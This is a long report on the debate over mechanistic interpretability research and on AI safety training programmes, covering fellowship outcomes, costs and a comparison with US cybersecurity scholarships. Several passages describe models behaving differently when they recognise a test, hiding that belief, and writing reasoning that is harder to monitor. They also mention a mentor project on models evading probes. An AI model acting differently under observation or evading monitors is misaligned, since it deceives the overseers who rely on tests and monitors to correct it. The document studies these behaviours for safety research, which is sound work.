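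The defender replied that the two models probably differ in a few crucial places, which researchers could study directly. That seems right when researchers already know which behaviour worries them. But the defender agreed that ruling out deception by listing every feature would require an explanation that is something like 99.9 percent complete. Partial explanations are therefore much better for finding a fault in a model than for showing that it has none.

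### The record of mechanistic methods

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue from the field's results. They describe a series of methods that caused excitement and then disappointed:

| Method | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Pictures of what makes a neuron respond (2015) | Many neurons responded to several unrelated things, and typical pictures were hard to read |
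| Maps of which parts of an image drove a decision | The maps barely changed when researchers randomised layers of the model |
| Finding the sentences that most activate a neuron | A clear pattern in one set of texts vanished in another |
| Tracing a circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters (2023) | It took months, and the result held up less well when the format of the task changed slightly |
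| Sparse autoencoders | They did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests |

Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns on interpretability research "roughly nonexistent" and want the field to have fewer resources. They think it struggles because a leading model's parameters fill terabytes, while a person can follow perhaps a paragraph of explanation. An explanation that short will leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They think AI researchers should start with larger patterns, as meteorologists do when they forecast the weather without following every molecule.

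This is a strong argument against trying to summarise a whole model. It is weaker against explaining a single answer, as Anthropic's researchers did with Dallas and Austin, because that doesn't require summarising everything else the model can do. The table also shows that researchers caught their own mistakes, though often only after others had started to rely on the methods.

Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. Hendrycks helped develop the method, so he has a stake in the comparison. Representation engineering is itself a form of interpretability, since it depends on reading and changing a model's activations. A beginner who took their advice would skip circuits but still learn to build probes and intervene in a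 model.

### Why Google DeepMind changed direction

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which it hoped would turn any activation into a list of readable features. The team measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt the original activations with a given number of features. Its designs improved on that measure, but Smith and his co-authors write that they didn't know what the improvement meant. No autoencoder rebuilds the activations perfectly, and nobody knew how small the error had to be for the features to be useful.

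The team learned more when they used the autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that were absent from the detector's training data. An ordinary linear probe can use all of the model's activity at one point. The alternative was a probe limited to a few autoencoder features. The team predicted that this simpler, more readable detector would work better on unfamiliar requests.

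The prediction was mostly wrong. According to the team's March 2025 progress report, the ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar requests. A detector that used a single feature couldn't fit its training examples. One that used about 20 features could, and it did well on new examples of the same kinds, but it was clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training autoencoders specially on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The team then gave autoencoder research a lower priority.

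The winning method was also an interpretability method, but much older and cheaper. The experiment is therefore evidence against investing heavily in autoencoders, but not against interpretability as a whole. It also tested only one use of autoencoders, and Smith and his co-authors still consider them useful for finding things nobody thought to look for.

In December 2025, Smith and his co-authors recommended that researchers choose a "proxy task", a task with a measurable result that tracks the real goal, and ask in advance whether success on it would convince them that they had made progress. They also recommended trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model, reading its written reasoning or training a probe, and designing something new only when those fail. They don't think that ambitious reverse engineering is useless or that everyone should stop doing it. Nanda was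 gloomier in an interview with Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, where he said the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead.

### Potts's answer to the sceptics

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) is one of the more careful defences of the field. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford University, wrote it for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised. He responds to the claim that models are too complex to understand much as Ho does, by arguing that they should be easier to study than living things. Experiments may be easier to run on models, but that doesn't show that a short explanation exists.

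Potts has better evidence against the claim that interpretability never improves anything. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see what an image model was responding to, and used it to design one of the best image classifiers of the time. The discovery of induction heads later led to better designs for some language models. Researchers also studied how models handled word order and found a better way to represent it, which helped models read much longer texts. Potts admits that this last example depends on a generous definition of interpretability.

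Potts largely agrees with the critics about safety. He discusses the ChatGPT update that flattered its users, which Ho had used as an example of what interpretability might do. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the model's post-training and system prompt, without identifying a circuit. In August 2025 Potts felt he still had no safety success story to point to. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would spend heavily on adversarial testing of its behaviour and treat interpretability as a serious long-term investment.

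### Evidence since the criticism

A better example appeared within months. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour had dropped to zero. The model had become good at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Anthropic's interpretability researchers found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 percent.

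Smith and his co-authors use this case to support their change of direction. Nanda (2025) notes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this basic method worked better than more complex ones. The case also answers Charbel-Raphaël's main objection fairly well. Prompting alone gave a misleadingly reassuring result because the model responded to signs that it was being tested. The 8 percent figure is less certain than the rise itself, since subtracting one direction may disturb other things in the model and only partly reduced its awareness of the test.

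More ambitious tools have also had some success. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, so the first has to include useful information for the rebuilding to work well. When Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The team confirmed its main findings with other methods. In an automated test, AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better with this tool than with the comparison methods.

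The sceptics had asked for this kind of comparison, though people had planted the fault. The descriptions can also be wrong, because training rewards the copies only for rebuilding the activation, not for describing it accurately. A critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that the first copy may describe thoughts the model never had, and that a reader can't tell which part of the activation produced which words.

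Anthropic's team conceded part of what Hendrycks and Hiscott said about full explanations when it announced a change of priorities on 3 December 2026. But Lindsey argues that interpretability has become more necessary for everyday safety work. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that read activations directly. Besides investigating incidents, it wants to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment.

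In 2023 critics could reasonably argue that reading a model's text was simpler than studying its internals and worked at least as well. That argument gets weaker as models leave more out of the text. Incident investigators also don't need a complete account of the model, because they only have to explain behavior they already know about. Still, Anthropic's need for such explanations doesn't show that its methods produce correct ones, and so far the company has mostly evaluated its own tools.

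Full reverse engineering still has defenders. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argues that researchers were wrong to think that models pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7 percent of a language model's neurons. Using better tools on the newer model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata made a preliminary estimate that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job and only 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained, treating each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. If the figures hold up, sparse autoencoders partly addressed a problem that models didn't have. But researchers would still need to show that they can use readable neurons to find faults that other methods miss.

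### Is interpretability short of trainees?

Compared with other parts of AI safety, interpretability doesn't look neglected. It had about a fifth of the full-time equivalents (FTEs) in McAleese's 2025 table, and 28 percent of the safety papers at the three leading machine-learning conferences. Shallow Review (2025), a survey of the field, gives higher staff numbers. It estimates 100 to 200 FTEs for *Reverse engineering*, 50 to 100 for *Monitoring concepts* (detecting particular concepts inside models), and 30 to 60 for pragmatic and other interpretability. These add up to 180 to 360, although some researchers appear in more than one category. The lower half of that range is close to the corrected version of McAleese's count.

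These counts of staff and papers don't show where newcomers are going. Garg looked at training directly in December 2026, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*. Garg, who had been applying for AI safety research jobs mostly without success, collected the projects and mentors' research areas that MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, four fellowships, had listed publicly. Garg labelled each listing by theme, treating it as a senior researcher's bet on what the next researchers should work on.

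Lists like these are a limited guide to shortages. One project may take a single trainee while another takes a whole team, and a remote project at SPAR counts the same as a funded place at MATS. The lists also depend on which mentors a programme accepts, and MATS had already planned to make interpretability less dominant. A fall in interpretability's share of projects could therefore reflect a programme's priorities rather than a lack of interested people.

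A better test would compare subfields by how many capable applicants they have for each place and how many trainees later find research jobs. Without those figures, the hiring evidence is the best guide. METR and the independent auditors are short of people for work that is mostly not interpretability, while interpretability has more applicants than it has mentors and posts for. If a programme could fund ten more places in either interpretability or evaluations, this evidence slightly favours evaluations, unless the trainees would learn skills useful in both.

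### Training people to change methods

People who disagree about interpretability would train newcomers differently. If Cammarata is right, the field needs specialists who know neurons and circuits well and can study them in large numbers. If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, it would do better with people who start from broad patterns of activity and from behaviour. Smith and his co-authors want researchers who choose a safety problem first and then use whatever solves it, even if the work no longer looks like mechanistic interpretability. They think mechanistic interpretability researchers have skills and research taste that carry over.

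Sparse autoencoders show the risk of training people in only one method. Someone who began a doctorate on them in autumn 2023, when they looked like a breakthrough, would have been about 18 months in when Google DeepMind made them a lower priority. The student's knowledge would have kept some value, since trainees on Anthropic's fellowship were still developing new kinds of autoencoder in June 2026. But a student who had never compared an autoencoder with a simple probe would have missed the most important result about the method.

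A short fellowship could teach that habit. Trainees might try to detect the same behaviour with prompting, a probe and an autoencoder, then test all three on unfamiliar examples. They would have to report which worked best, even if they preferred another method. These skills would also be useful in evaluations and auditing, so the training would keep much of its value if the critics are right.

Training only generalists has a drawback, because someone has to develop a new method before anyone can compare it with the old ones. According to the critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, when researchers must beat simple methods on every project, the work that survives is whatever wins the comparison, even if nobody understands the model any better. A commenter on Smith's post similarly asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the practical effects of their theories before inventing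 them. Doctorates and permanent research posts suit the development of new methods better than a three-month placement does, and the field needs fewer people for this work.

### What would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would come from a blind trial in which several teams received the same models, with equal time and computing power. Half the teams could read and change the models' activations, while the others could use only prompts, outputs and written reasoning. The exercise Amodei described had no such comparison. The test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did, but it used a planted fault.

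A stronger trial would use faults that arose in ordinary training. A company could take models whose problems were discovered only after release, such as the flattering version of ChatGPT, and give them to investigators who didn't know what users had found. The trial would also need to count false alarms, since a team that reports twenty possible faults in every model will usually include the real one.

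If teams with access to a model's internals repeatedly found serious faults that teams without access missed, the critics' main argument would fail, at least for that kind of fault. Lindsey's argument implies that the advantage of access should grow with newer models that write out less of their reasoning. If the advantage stayed near zero even for those models, training interpretability researchers ahead of people who test behaviour would be hard to justify.

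The trial would have to record which tools the successful teams used. If they succeeded mainly by using simple probes and steering, programmes could teach those methods in months to people from many parts of AI safety. Success that depended on detailed maps of neurons and circuits would be a reason to train more specialists.

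## Do training programmes turn applicants into working researchers?

What programmes teach matters little unless they bring in people who would otherwise have stayed out of the field. People who want many more interpretability researchers usually assume that each extra training place produces an extra researcher. Those who think a shortage of mentors and jobs limits the field expect many places to go to people who would have entered anyway, or who won't find a job afterwards. The programmes' published results are fairly good evidence of what trainees do and where they go next, but much weaker evidence of how many would have got there without the training.

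### Learning alone

Nanda recommends that newcomers who know some Python and basic machine learning teach themselves in three stages. In the first, which lasts a month at most, the learner writes a small language model from scratch and practises a few standard techniques, such as training a probe or copying activations from one run of a model into another to see which ones change the answer.

The first experiments can be very small. In one exercise, the learner has a chatbot write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them through GPT-2 Small, and subtracts the average activations for the sad prompts from the average for the happy ones. Adding the difference to the model's activations as it generates text should make the text more cheerful. The learner can check this by having another model rate the results.

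In the second stage, which takes two to four weeks, the learner does throwaway projects of one to five days each. Nanda suggests changing approach after two hours without learning anything, and spending at least an hour at the end of each project working out what went wrong. In the third stage, the learner works in sprints of one to two weeks, drops the project after each sprint unless it looks really promising, and eventually writes up a project for others to read. Someone studying full-time could reach this stage in about two months.

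Nobody keeps a list of people who study alone, so their success rate is unknown. *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* gives a hint from TARA, a part-time course with Saturday sessions. Participants put their chance of finishing the same material alone at 41.8 percent on average, and nine of the 19 who answered put it at 30 percent or lower. People who trust themselves to study alone have less reason to join a course, so the average may be too low for learners in general.

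### ARENA's five weeks

TARA takes its material from ARENA, a full-time course in London that ran for five weeks in May and June 2026. On a typical day, participants attend a morning lecture and then work through coding exercises in pairs while teaching assistants answer questions. The first week is optional and covers the basics of neural networks. The next three cover interpretability, reinforcement learning, and testing language models. Participants spend the last week on a project of their own.

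ARENA teaches interpretability for one week, and participants reproduce well-known results using probes, sparse autoencoders and graphs of a model's computation. Of the 571 applicants, 26 finished, and they were hardly beginners. Twelve held or were working towards doctorates, and eight had already done some work or research in AI safety.

On average, ARENA participants rated their interpretability skills at 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 6.4 after it. They thought the week's material would have taken them 2.4 weeks to learn alone. ARENA didn't test them independently, and some said they and others had got only about halfway through the planned exercises.

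When ARENA's course ended, six participants had full-time AI safety jobs waiting, but all six had received their offers before it began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of which ARENA attributes to its programme and the shared office it uses. Thirteen more were applying for jobs or planned to. At that stage, ARENA could therefore point to an effect on employment only in those two hiring processes, though more may have followed.

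### Part-time research with a mentor

SPAR listed 137 projects for spring 2026, on subjects from biosecurity to the legal status of AI systems. Trainees spend about three months on a question that a mentor has chosen. They work part-time, so they can keep a job or continue a degree.

Xavier Poncini of Simplex, a small interpretability organisation, offered one of the projects. A very small model trained on sequences from a hidden process develops an internal map of the states the process might be in. The trainee would use probes to test whether a prompt alone can create a similar map inside a large language model. Another mentor, Rohan Gupta, wanted to know whether models can keep probes from reading their internal states. Trainees on these projects do original research much sooner than they would at ARENA, but get less teaching in the basics.

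### Full-time fellowships

In summer 2026, MATS fellows worked with a mentor for 12 weeks in Berkeley, in London or remotely. The programme also has seminars two or three times a week. By the middle of the programme, according to MATS, each fellow writes a report on the danger the project addresses, how the work could reduce it, and what the fellow will produce. In past rounds, fellows then presented their results at a symposium.

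Twelve weeks is often too short to finish a paper, so many fellows apply for an extension of several months. MATS has recently accepted about 80 percent of these applicants.

Most fellows eventually publish. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found at least one publication for 57 of the 75 fellows from summer 2024 and 57 of the 96 from summer 2025. The figure was only 12 of 87 for winter 2026, but those fellows had had just a few months to publish.

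Employment is harder to judge. MATS reports that 75 percent of people who took part before 2026 now work in "AI alignment, transparency, and security". That category includes policy and security as well as interpretability, and the work may not be a permanent job.

In an older, more detailed follow-up, MATS heard from 18 of the 36 fellows who had stayed for an extension in 2024. About five months later, 61 percent were working full-time on AI safety. But a third of the 18 were doing independent research, 22 percent were in doctoral programmes, and three had no work, although almost everyone had hoped to join an existing organisation. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a leading AI company and then did so. Hiring has grown a great deal since, so today's fellows may do better.

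The Anthropic Fellows Program offers a more direct route to a job. Fellows spend four months on projects that Anthropic's researchers propose, and they don't need a doctorate or previous experience in machine learning. According to Anthropic, more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 65 percent have published work from the fellowship. Fellows helped create the software for tracing a model's computation that Anthropic released publicly in May 2025. Anthropic says it later hired over 35 percent of fellows, but that figure includes many people outside interpretability, because the programme also covers security, model welfare and several other subjects.

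Goodfire's fellowship is entirely about interpretability. Goodfire (2025) planned to take on several research and engineering fellows that autumn to work full-time in San Francisco with senior staff on its core projects. The fellowship was open to early- and mid-career applicants. Goodfire pays for computing and gives each fellow a mentor, but the position is fixed-term and doesn't guarantee a job afterwards. Fellows also need permission to work in the United States, which excludes many of the people who apply to remote programmes.

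### Doctorates

A doctoral student usually spends part of the first year or two on courses and teaching, then works mainly on research and meets a supervisor regularly. A doctorate takes much longer than a fellowship, but the student has time to pursue several projects, abandon some, and learn to choose better ones. Graduates are also more likely than fellows to be ready to supervise others.

Many people do both a doctorate and a fellowship, so adding up the graduates of every route would count them twice. Of the 33 trainees Nanda took in four recent rounds, nine were doing or had recently finished a doctorate in machine learning. Others start a doctorate after a fellowship, as some of the 2024 extension fellows did.

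### Retraining security professionals

Cybersecurity workers seem like natural recruits. Many can program, and incident responders are used to working out what happened inside a system from incomplete evidence. They would need to learn how neural networks work and how to design research, which could take some months. If one in 10,000 of the world's 5.5 million security workers moved to interpretability, the field would gain 550 people, more than twice the highest estimate of its size based on McAleese's count.

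Few people from cybersecurity seem to have moved into interpretability through the main programmes. Only one of ARENA's 26 participants was a cybersecurity practitioner. Nanda's 33 trainees included former software engineers, two financial traders, a physicist and a neuroscientist, but he listed nobody from security. Anthropic, though, mentions cybersecurity among the backgrounds of its successful fellows.

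Pay is one likely obstacle. The MATS stipend for summer 2026 was $15,000 for 12 weeks, equivalent to about $65,000 a year, plus housing and meals. The median information security analyst in the United States earned about $125,000 in 2024. An analyst with a family and a mortgage would have to accept a temporary pay cut of nearly half, and perhaps move for the summer, with no promise of a job at the end. Anthropic pays enough to avoid this problem but takes far too few people to retrain a profession.

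Security workers can also contribute to AI safety without leaving security. MATS has a systems security track, and SPAR's spring list included a project on working out what an AI chip is computing from its radio signals or power use. Fellows at Anthropic built AI agents that found flaws worth $4.6 million in blockchain programs. An experienced security worker could be useful on projects like these almost immediately, but would start as a junior in interpretability. Retraining schemes for security staff will therefore probably lead more people to protect AI systems than to study their internals.

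### Where 647 fellows went

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* is the broadest record of what happens after a fellowship. Clay manually reviewed 647 LinkedIn profiles of current and past participants in nine fellowships that seemed advanced enough to lead straight to a job. MATS accounted for 218 of the profiles. Several of the other programmes train people for policy work, and one, Tarbell, trains journalists.

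About 12 percent of the fellows had done another fellowship beforehand, and 11 percent did another one afterwards. The share who did another afterwards ranged from zero at the two smallest programmes to 20 percent at ERA, and was 7 percent at MATS. Clay thought repeating fellowships was inefficient, since none of the nine programmes was meant to be much more advanced than the others. A commenter replied that a fellowship is in effect a career-change grant with a mentor, and that some people will need six months instead of three. That seems reasonable, though each repeat takes a place that a newcomer could have had.

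The profiles also show how people move between the shorter programmes and MATS. Clay found that MATS had 13 direct links with SPAR, seven with ARENA, and nine with AI Safety Camp, which organises part-time research teams. The true numbers are probably higher, because people often leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles.

Clay estimated that around 80 percent of the fellows were still working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. Another 4.5 percent, about 30 people, worked at leading AI companies but not on their safety teams. Clay produced these figures quickly, partly with AI tools, and had no formal definition of working in AI safety. Two readers were surprised that the share was so high.

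The sample may be part of the reason. Clay could find only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, and someone who has left the field has less reason to mention it. The 218 MATS profiles are about half of the 446 fellows MATS had counted when it advertised its summer 2026 round. The true share for a programme with that coverage would be about 40 percent if everyone Clay missed had left the field, though that's an extreme assumption.

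The published results also don't separate interpretability from other subjects or show how long people stay. They have no comparison group, so we can't tell from them what a fellowship changed.

### What a training place costs

The available cost figures differ enormously, partly because they cover different things:

| Route | Length | Cost per person | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | Some weeks, part-time | $600 to $3,000 | Organisers' budget |
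| Self-study | 2 months | $9,000 | Living costs |
| MATS | 12 weeks | $40,800 | One additional fellow |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months | $127,000 | Stipend and computing |
| Doctorate | 4 to 6 years | $240,000 to $360,000 | Student support |

Three of the rows use figures from Holton and Yagudin of Arb Research, who studied AI Safety Camp at its organisers' request. The camp's proposed budget was $60,000 to $300,000 a year for about 100 participants. They found that grants from one AI safety funder to people learning new skills averaged $53,000 a year, and estimated that supporting a doctoral student costs roughly $60,000 a year. Universities and governments pay for many doctorates, so doctorates can be cheap for AI safety donors even though they are the most expensive route overall.

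The MATS figure comes from Kidd, who gave it when asking donors to help expand the 2026 programmes. It is probably out of date, because the stipend and computing for each fellow rose from $27,000 in summer 2026 to $43,200 for winter 2027. If other costs stayed the same, an additional place now costs about $57,000.

*Anthropic Fellows Program 2026* reports that Anthropic pays a stipend of $3,850 a week and spends about $15,000 a month on computing. Anthropic would have spent some of that money on research anyway, so the total overstates the cost of the training alone.

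### From applicants to interpretability jobs

MATS publishes enough to follow one group most of the way. Its empirical track, for people who run experiments on models, includes most of its interpretability projects. The first three rows below are counts from MATS for summer 2026, and the others are estimates of what might happen to those fellows:

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Applied to the empirical track | 1,683 |
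| Ranked by at least one mentor | 147 |
| Received an offer | 107 |
| Work on interpretability during the fellowship | about 30 |
| Later work in some part of AI safety | about 23 |
| Later hold a full-time interpretability job | 4 to 23 |

The estimate of 30 assumes that everyone offered a place accepts it and that 28 percent of places go to interpretability, matching its share of AI safety papers. If 75 percent of those people stay in the field, which is MATS's figure, about 23 remain. The number with full-time interpretability jobs is very likely to be lower, because some will move to other subjects or begin doctorates.

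The lower figure comes from Nanda's own trainees. In August 2025 he wrote that seven of his past MATS fellows were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies. He had mentored about 50 people by then, so the share is about 14 percent. This count leaves out people at Goodfire, at universities and in government, and some of the 50 were still in training. Nanda's trainees are also selected unusually rigorously, so fellows with other mentors might do worse.

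At $40,800 a place, the 30 fellows would cost about $1.2 million. If 23 of them get interpretability jobs, that is $54,000 per person hired, or about $290,000 if only four do. At the winter 2027 rates, both costs per person would be about 40 percent higher.

These figures don't include the time that all the applicants spent applying. MATS tells applicants to set aside a few hours for the first form, and those who reach the coding test need another three to five. If each of the 1,683 applicants spent just three hours, the total was about 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work.

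Even $290,000 is less than the lowest base salary that Anthropic advertises for an interpretability researcher, $315,000 a year. MATS would be a good investment if it added a researcher to the field for $290,000, but some of its participants might have become researchers without it.

### Would they have got there anyway?

Programmes pick applicants who look likely to succeed, and those people might have succeeded without the programme. In its summer 2026 applications, MATS found that references from AI safety organisations predicted selection better than other kinds of reference. Someone with such a reference already has a contact in the field. A high success rate among fellows therefore reflects both good selection and good training, and the rate alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

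Among the summer 2024 MATS fellows, 31 of the 33 who went on to an extension had a publication, compared with 26 of the 42 who didn't. An extension gives people time to finish a paper, which surely helps. But MATS had required a mentor's endorsement and a strong research plan for its previous extension, and fellows without a promising result had less reason to apply. Some of the 32-point gap therefore probably comes from differences between the two groups that existed before the extension began.

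Holton and Yagudin tried to account for selection in their study of AI Safety Camp. In their survey, 17 of 24 respondents (71 percent) said they worked on AI safety or had a side project in it. The researchers then traced 101 participants from three earlier camps, whether or not they had answered a survey. Of these, 21 had published nothing before the camp but had since published on AI or AI safety, not counting the camp project. After the researchers removed everyone who already had relevant research experience, only eight were left whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

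That is 8 percent instead of 71, though it is still a judgement made from public records. Some of the eight might have entered the field anyway, and the camp may have helped some of the people removed from the count. Arb's directors had also attended the camp and had friends among those involved. A low rate can still be worth paying for when places are cheap. Assuming that the camp changes 5 to 10 percent of participants' careers, Holton and Yagudin estimate that each additional researcher costs roughly $12,000 to $30,000, with extremes of $6,000 and $60,000.

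The same calculation works for MATS. Divide the cost of a place by the difference between the share of fellows who work in AI safety and the share who would have done so without the fellowship:

| Share who would have entered anyway | Researchers added per 100 places | Cost of each added researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50 | $82,000 |
| 50% | 25 | $163,000 |
| 65% | 10 | $408,000 |
| 70% | 5 | $816,000 |

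The table uses 75 percent as the share of fellows who end up in the field, and nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The table covers all of AI safety, so an added interpretability researcher would cost more. It also counts only whether people enter the field. A fellowship could still be worthwhile if it helps someone who would have entered anyway to start a year earlier or do much better research.

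In a 2025 MATS survey that drew 123 replies, 32 fellows credited the programme with better research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. People who had done well were more likely to reply. A better CV or reference can also help a fellow win a job without making the fellow any better at it. Employers may still benefit because they find good people more easily, but the number of researchers stays the same if somebody else would have taken the post.

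### Comparing people on either side of the line

To measure a programme's effect, researchers need to compare its fellows with very similar people who didn't get in. The best comparison is with applicants who only just missed a place. If two applicants were almost tied and only one got in, a large difference in their later careers is more likely to come from the programme. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

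*The effects of an early career international mobility grant on scientific performance* used this design with data from the Dutch Research Council, which funds young researchers to work abroad. Rejected applicants were as likely to stay in academia as those who won the grant. A funder that looked only at the winners would have seen many successful academics and might have credited the grant. AI safety could be different because it has far fewer employers and grants than academia, so a rejected applicant has fewer other ways to enter the field.

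MATS has two cut-offs that researchers might use. The first is on a score that decided most advances to mentor review on the empirical track in summer 2026. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that half of the score measures research skills, 35 percent technical ability and 15 percent soft skills such as communication. Applicants just above and below this cut-off would be easy to compare, but hardly any in either group get a place. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had advanced in the normal way. A comparison here would therefore measure the effect of having a mentor read one's application, which is probably close to zero.

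Comparing applicants on either side of the line between an offer and the waiting list is more useful. Mentors ranked everyone in both groups, so researchers could compare the 63 people on the summer 2026 waiting list with the 63 lowest-ranked people who got offers, matching them by mentor where possible. They would record each person's publications, degrees and previous AI safety work at the time of the decision to check whether the two groups were similar.

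They would then look everyone up after one, two and three years. Public records are better than a survey for this, since rejected applicants have little reason to answer one. The main outcome should be specific, such as a paid full-time post in interpretability. Publications and research funding would be useful secondary measures. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) also tracks research funding for applicants in British medicine. Ideally, experts would rate each person's best work without knowing who had been a fellow.

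One round would give only a rough answer. Suppose that after two years 75 percent of the people with offers worked in AI safety, compared with 55 percent of those on the waiting list. With 63 people in each group, the margin of error on that 20-point difference would be about 16 points. Pooling three rounds of the same size would reduce it to about 9 points. For interpretability alone, with perhaps 16 people in each group, the margin for one round would be 32 points, so the study would need many rounds or several programmes.

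Some rejected applicants will get a place from the waiting list when someone else declines. Others will apply again, as 569 of the summer 2026 applicants already had, or join another fellowship. Researchers should still analyse everyone in the group to which the first decision assigned them, because reassigning people would move the most persistent from one group to the other. The result would then show what an offer from MATS adds to the applicant's next-best option, which is what a donor choosing between programmes needs to know. It would be less useful for predicting what would happen if every fellowship closed.

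A lottery would show more clearly whether training programmes turn applicants into working researchers. A mentor with two places left might name four applicants who seem equally good, and MATS could draw two of them at random. Choosing among close candidates is already partly chance, even though organisers tend to dislike leaving admission to it. Application data explained at most about a third of the variation in mentors' later ratings, and assessors can disagree sharply. In summer 2026, 14 of Nanda's trainees failed the general MATS score, but at least one mentor still ranked eight of them.

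Neither method would measure how many trainees fill jobs that would otherwise have stayed empty. Suppose Anthropic has one opening, and a fellow gets it ahead of someone from the waiting list. The comparison would count one success and one failure, but the field would have the same number of researchers as it would have had without the fellowship. To find out whether training makes the field bigger, researchers would also have to ask employers how many posts went unfilled for lack of a good enough candidate, and whether that number fell as more people finished the programmes.

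## Did more training end the cybersecurity shortage?

For about 25 years, the United States has tried to end a shortage of cybersecurity workers with training programmes. The profession has grown enormously, yet the best-known estimate of the shortage reached its highest level in 2024. Supporters of more interpretability training can cite the growth, while people who think the field is limited by jobs or money can cite the shortage. Neither is much use as evidence unless we know how many people the programmes trained and what the estimate measured.

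### Scholarships for government work

The CyberCorps Scholarship for Service (SFS) pays for up to three years of a student's cybersecurity degree, with a stipend. In return, graduates must work in government cybersecurity for as long as their scholarship lasted. The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads the programme, which dates from 2000 and enrolled its first 31 students in autumn 2001. The programme had 5,341 graduates by October 2025 and a budget of about $72 million that year, according to NSF's *2025 SFS Biennial Report* (2026). By 2022 it had awarded $621 million to about 4,700 people, or roughly $132,000 each, according to the news site MeriTalk.

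CyberCorps has produced about 220 graduates a year. All its graduates to date would make up 0.4 percent of the 1.3 million people who ISC2 estimates work in cybersecurity in the United States. The program was therefore far too small to end a national shortage, though its main purpose was to supply the government with workers.

For most of its history, the program placed its graduates well. NSF reports that 95.3 percent found qualifying posts. Both sides have good reasons to make a match, because agencies can hire these graduates without the usual open competition, and graduates who don't complete their service have to repay the money. But the rate covers everyone since 2001, so a year that left 100 graduates without a post would lower it by less than two points. Single-year rates are more informative. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* gives 97 percent for the class of 2013 and 95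 percent for 2014.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined CyberCorps in 2022. GAO's *Cybersecurity Workforce* found that the programme's managers fully met 13 legal requirements and partly met six. Only 32 to 50 percent of recipients answered the programme's surveys, which GAO considered too few for reliable results. GAO also criticised NSF for having no strategy to manage risks, such as graduates failing to complete their service.

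In 2025 many CyberCorps graduates couldn't complete the government service their scholarships required because the government had stopped hiring. Students usually look for posts at a compulsory January job fair in Washington, according to Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* (2025). At the January 2025 fair, 946 students met 338 agency representatives, compared with 835 students and 426 representatives a year earlier. Agencies then froze hiring and withdrew some of the jobs and internships they had offered. Graduates have 18 months to find a qualifying post before their scholarships turn into loans, often of more than $100,000. By that autumn, more than 200 students had organised to look for a solution, according to CyberScoop's *Cyber scholarship-for-service students say government has pulled rug on them*. In the programme's early years, the agreement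 released graduates from the service requirement if the government had no job for them.

NSF paused new enrolment in CyberCorps in autumn 2025 and resumed it in January 2026. The government's personnel office also planned to give graduates more time to meet their job obligations and had not yet moved anyone into repayment, according to MeriTalk's *OPM NSF defer job obligations for CyberCorps graduates amid shutdown*. In April 2026 CISA cancelled its summer internships for CyberCorps students, two months after telling them to expect 100 places, according to CyberScoop's *CISA cancels summer internships for cyber scholarship students amid DHS funding lapse*. The personnel office was confident that nearly all eligible participants would have posts within a couple of months. In July NSF announced the first awards under an expanded version of the programme that also covers AI.

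### Standards, apprenticeships and a British scheme

The National Security Agency (NSA) named its first university centres of excellence in 1999. The agency checks that a college's cybersecurity courses cover the required subjects, and the college can then advertise the designation. More than 400 colleges now have this designation. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these colleges awarded almost half of American bachelor's degrees in cybersecurity subjects in 2020. They also awarded 40 percent of bachelor's degrees in all subjects, so most of their share reflects their size. Students and colleges pay for much of the teaching, and no overall cost is available.

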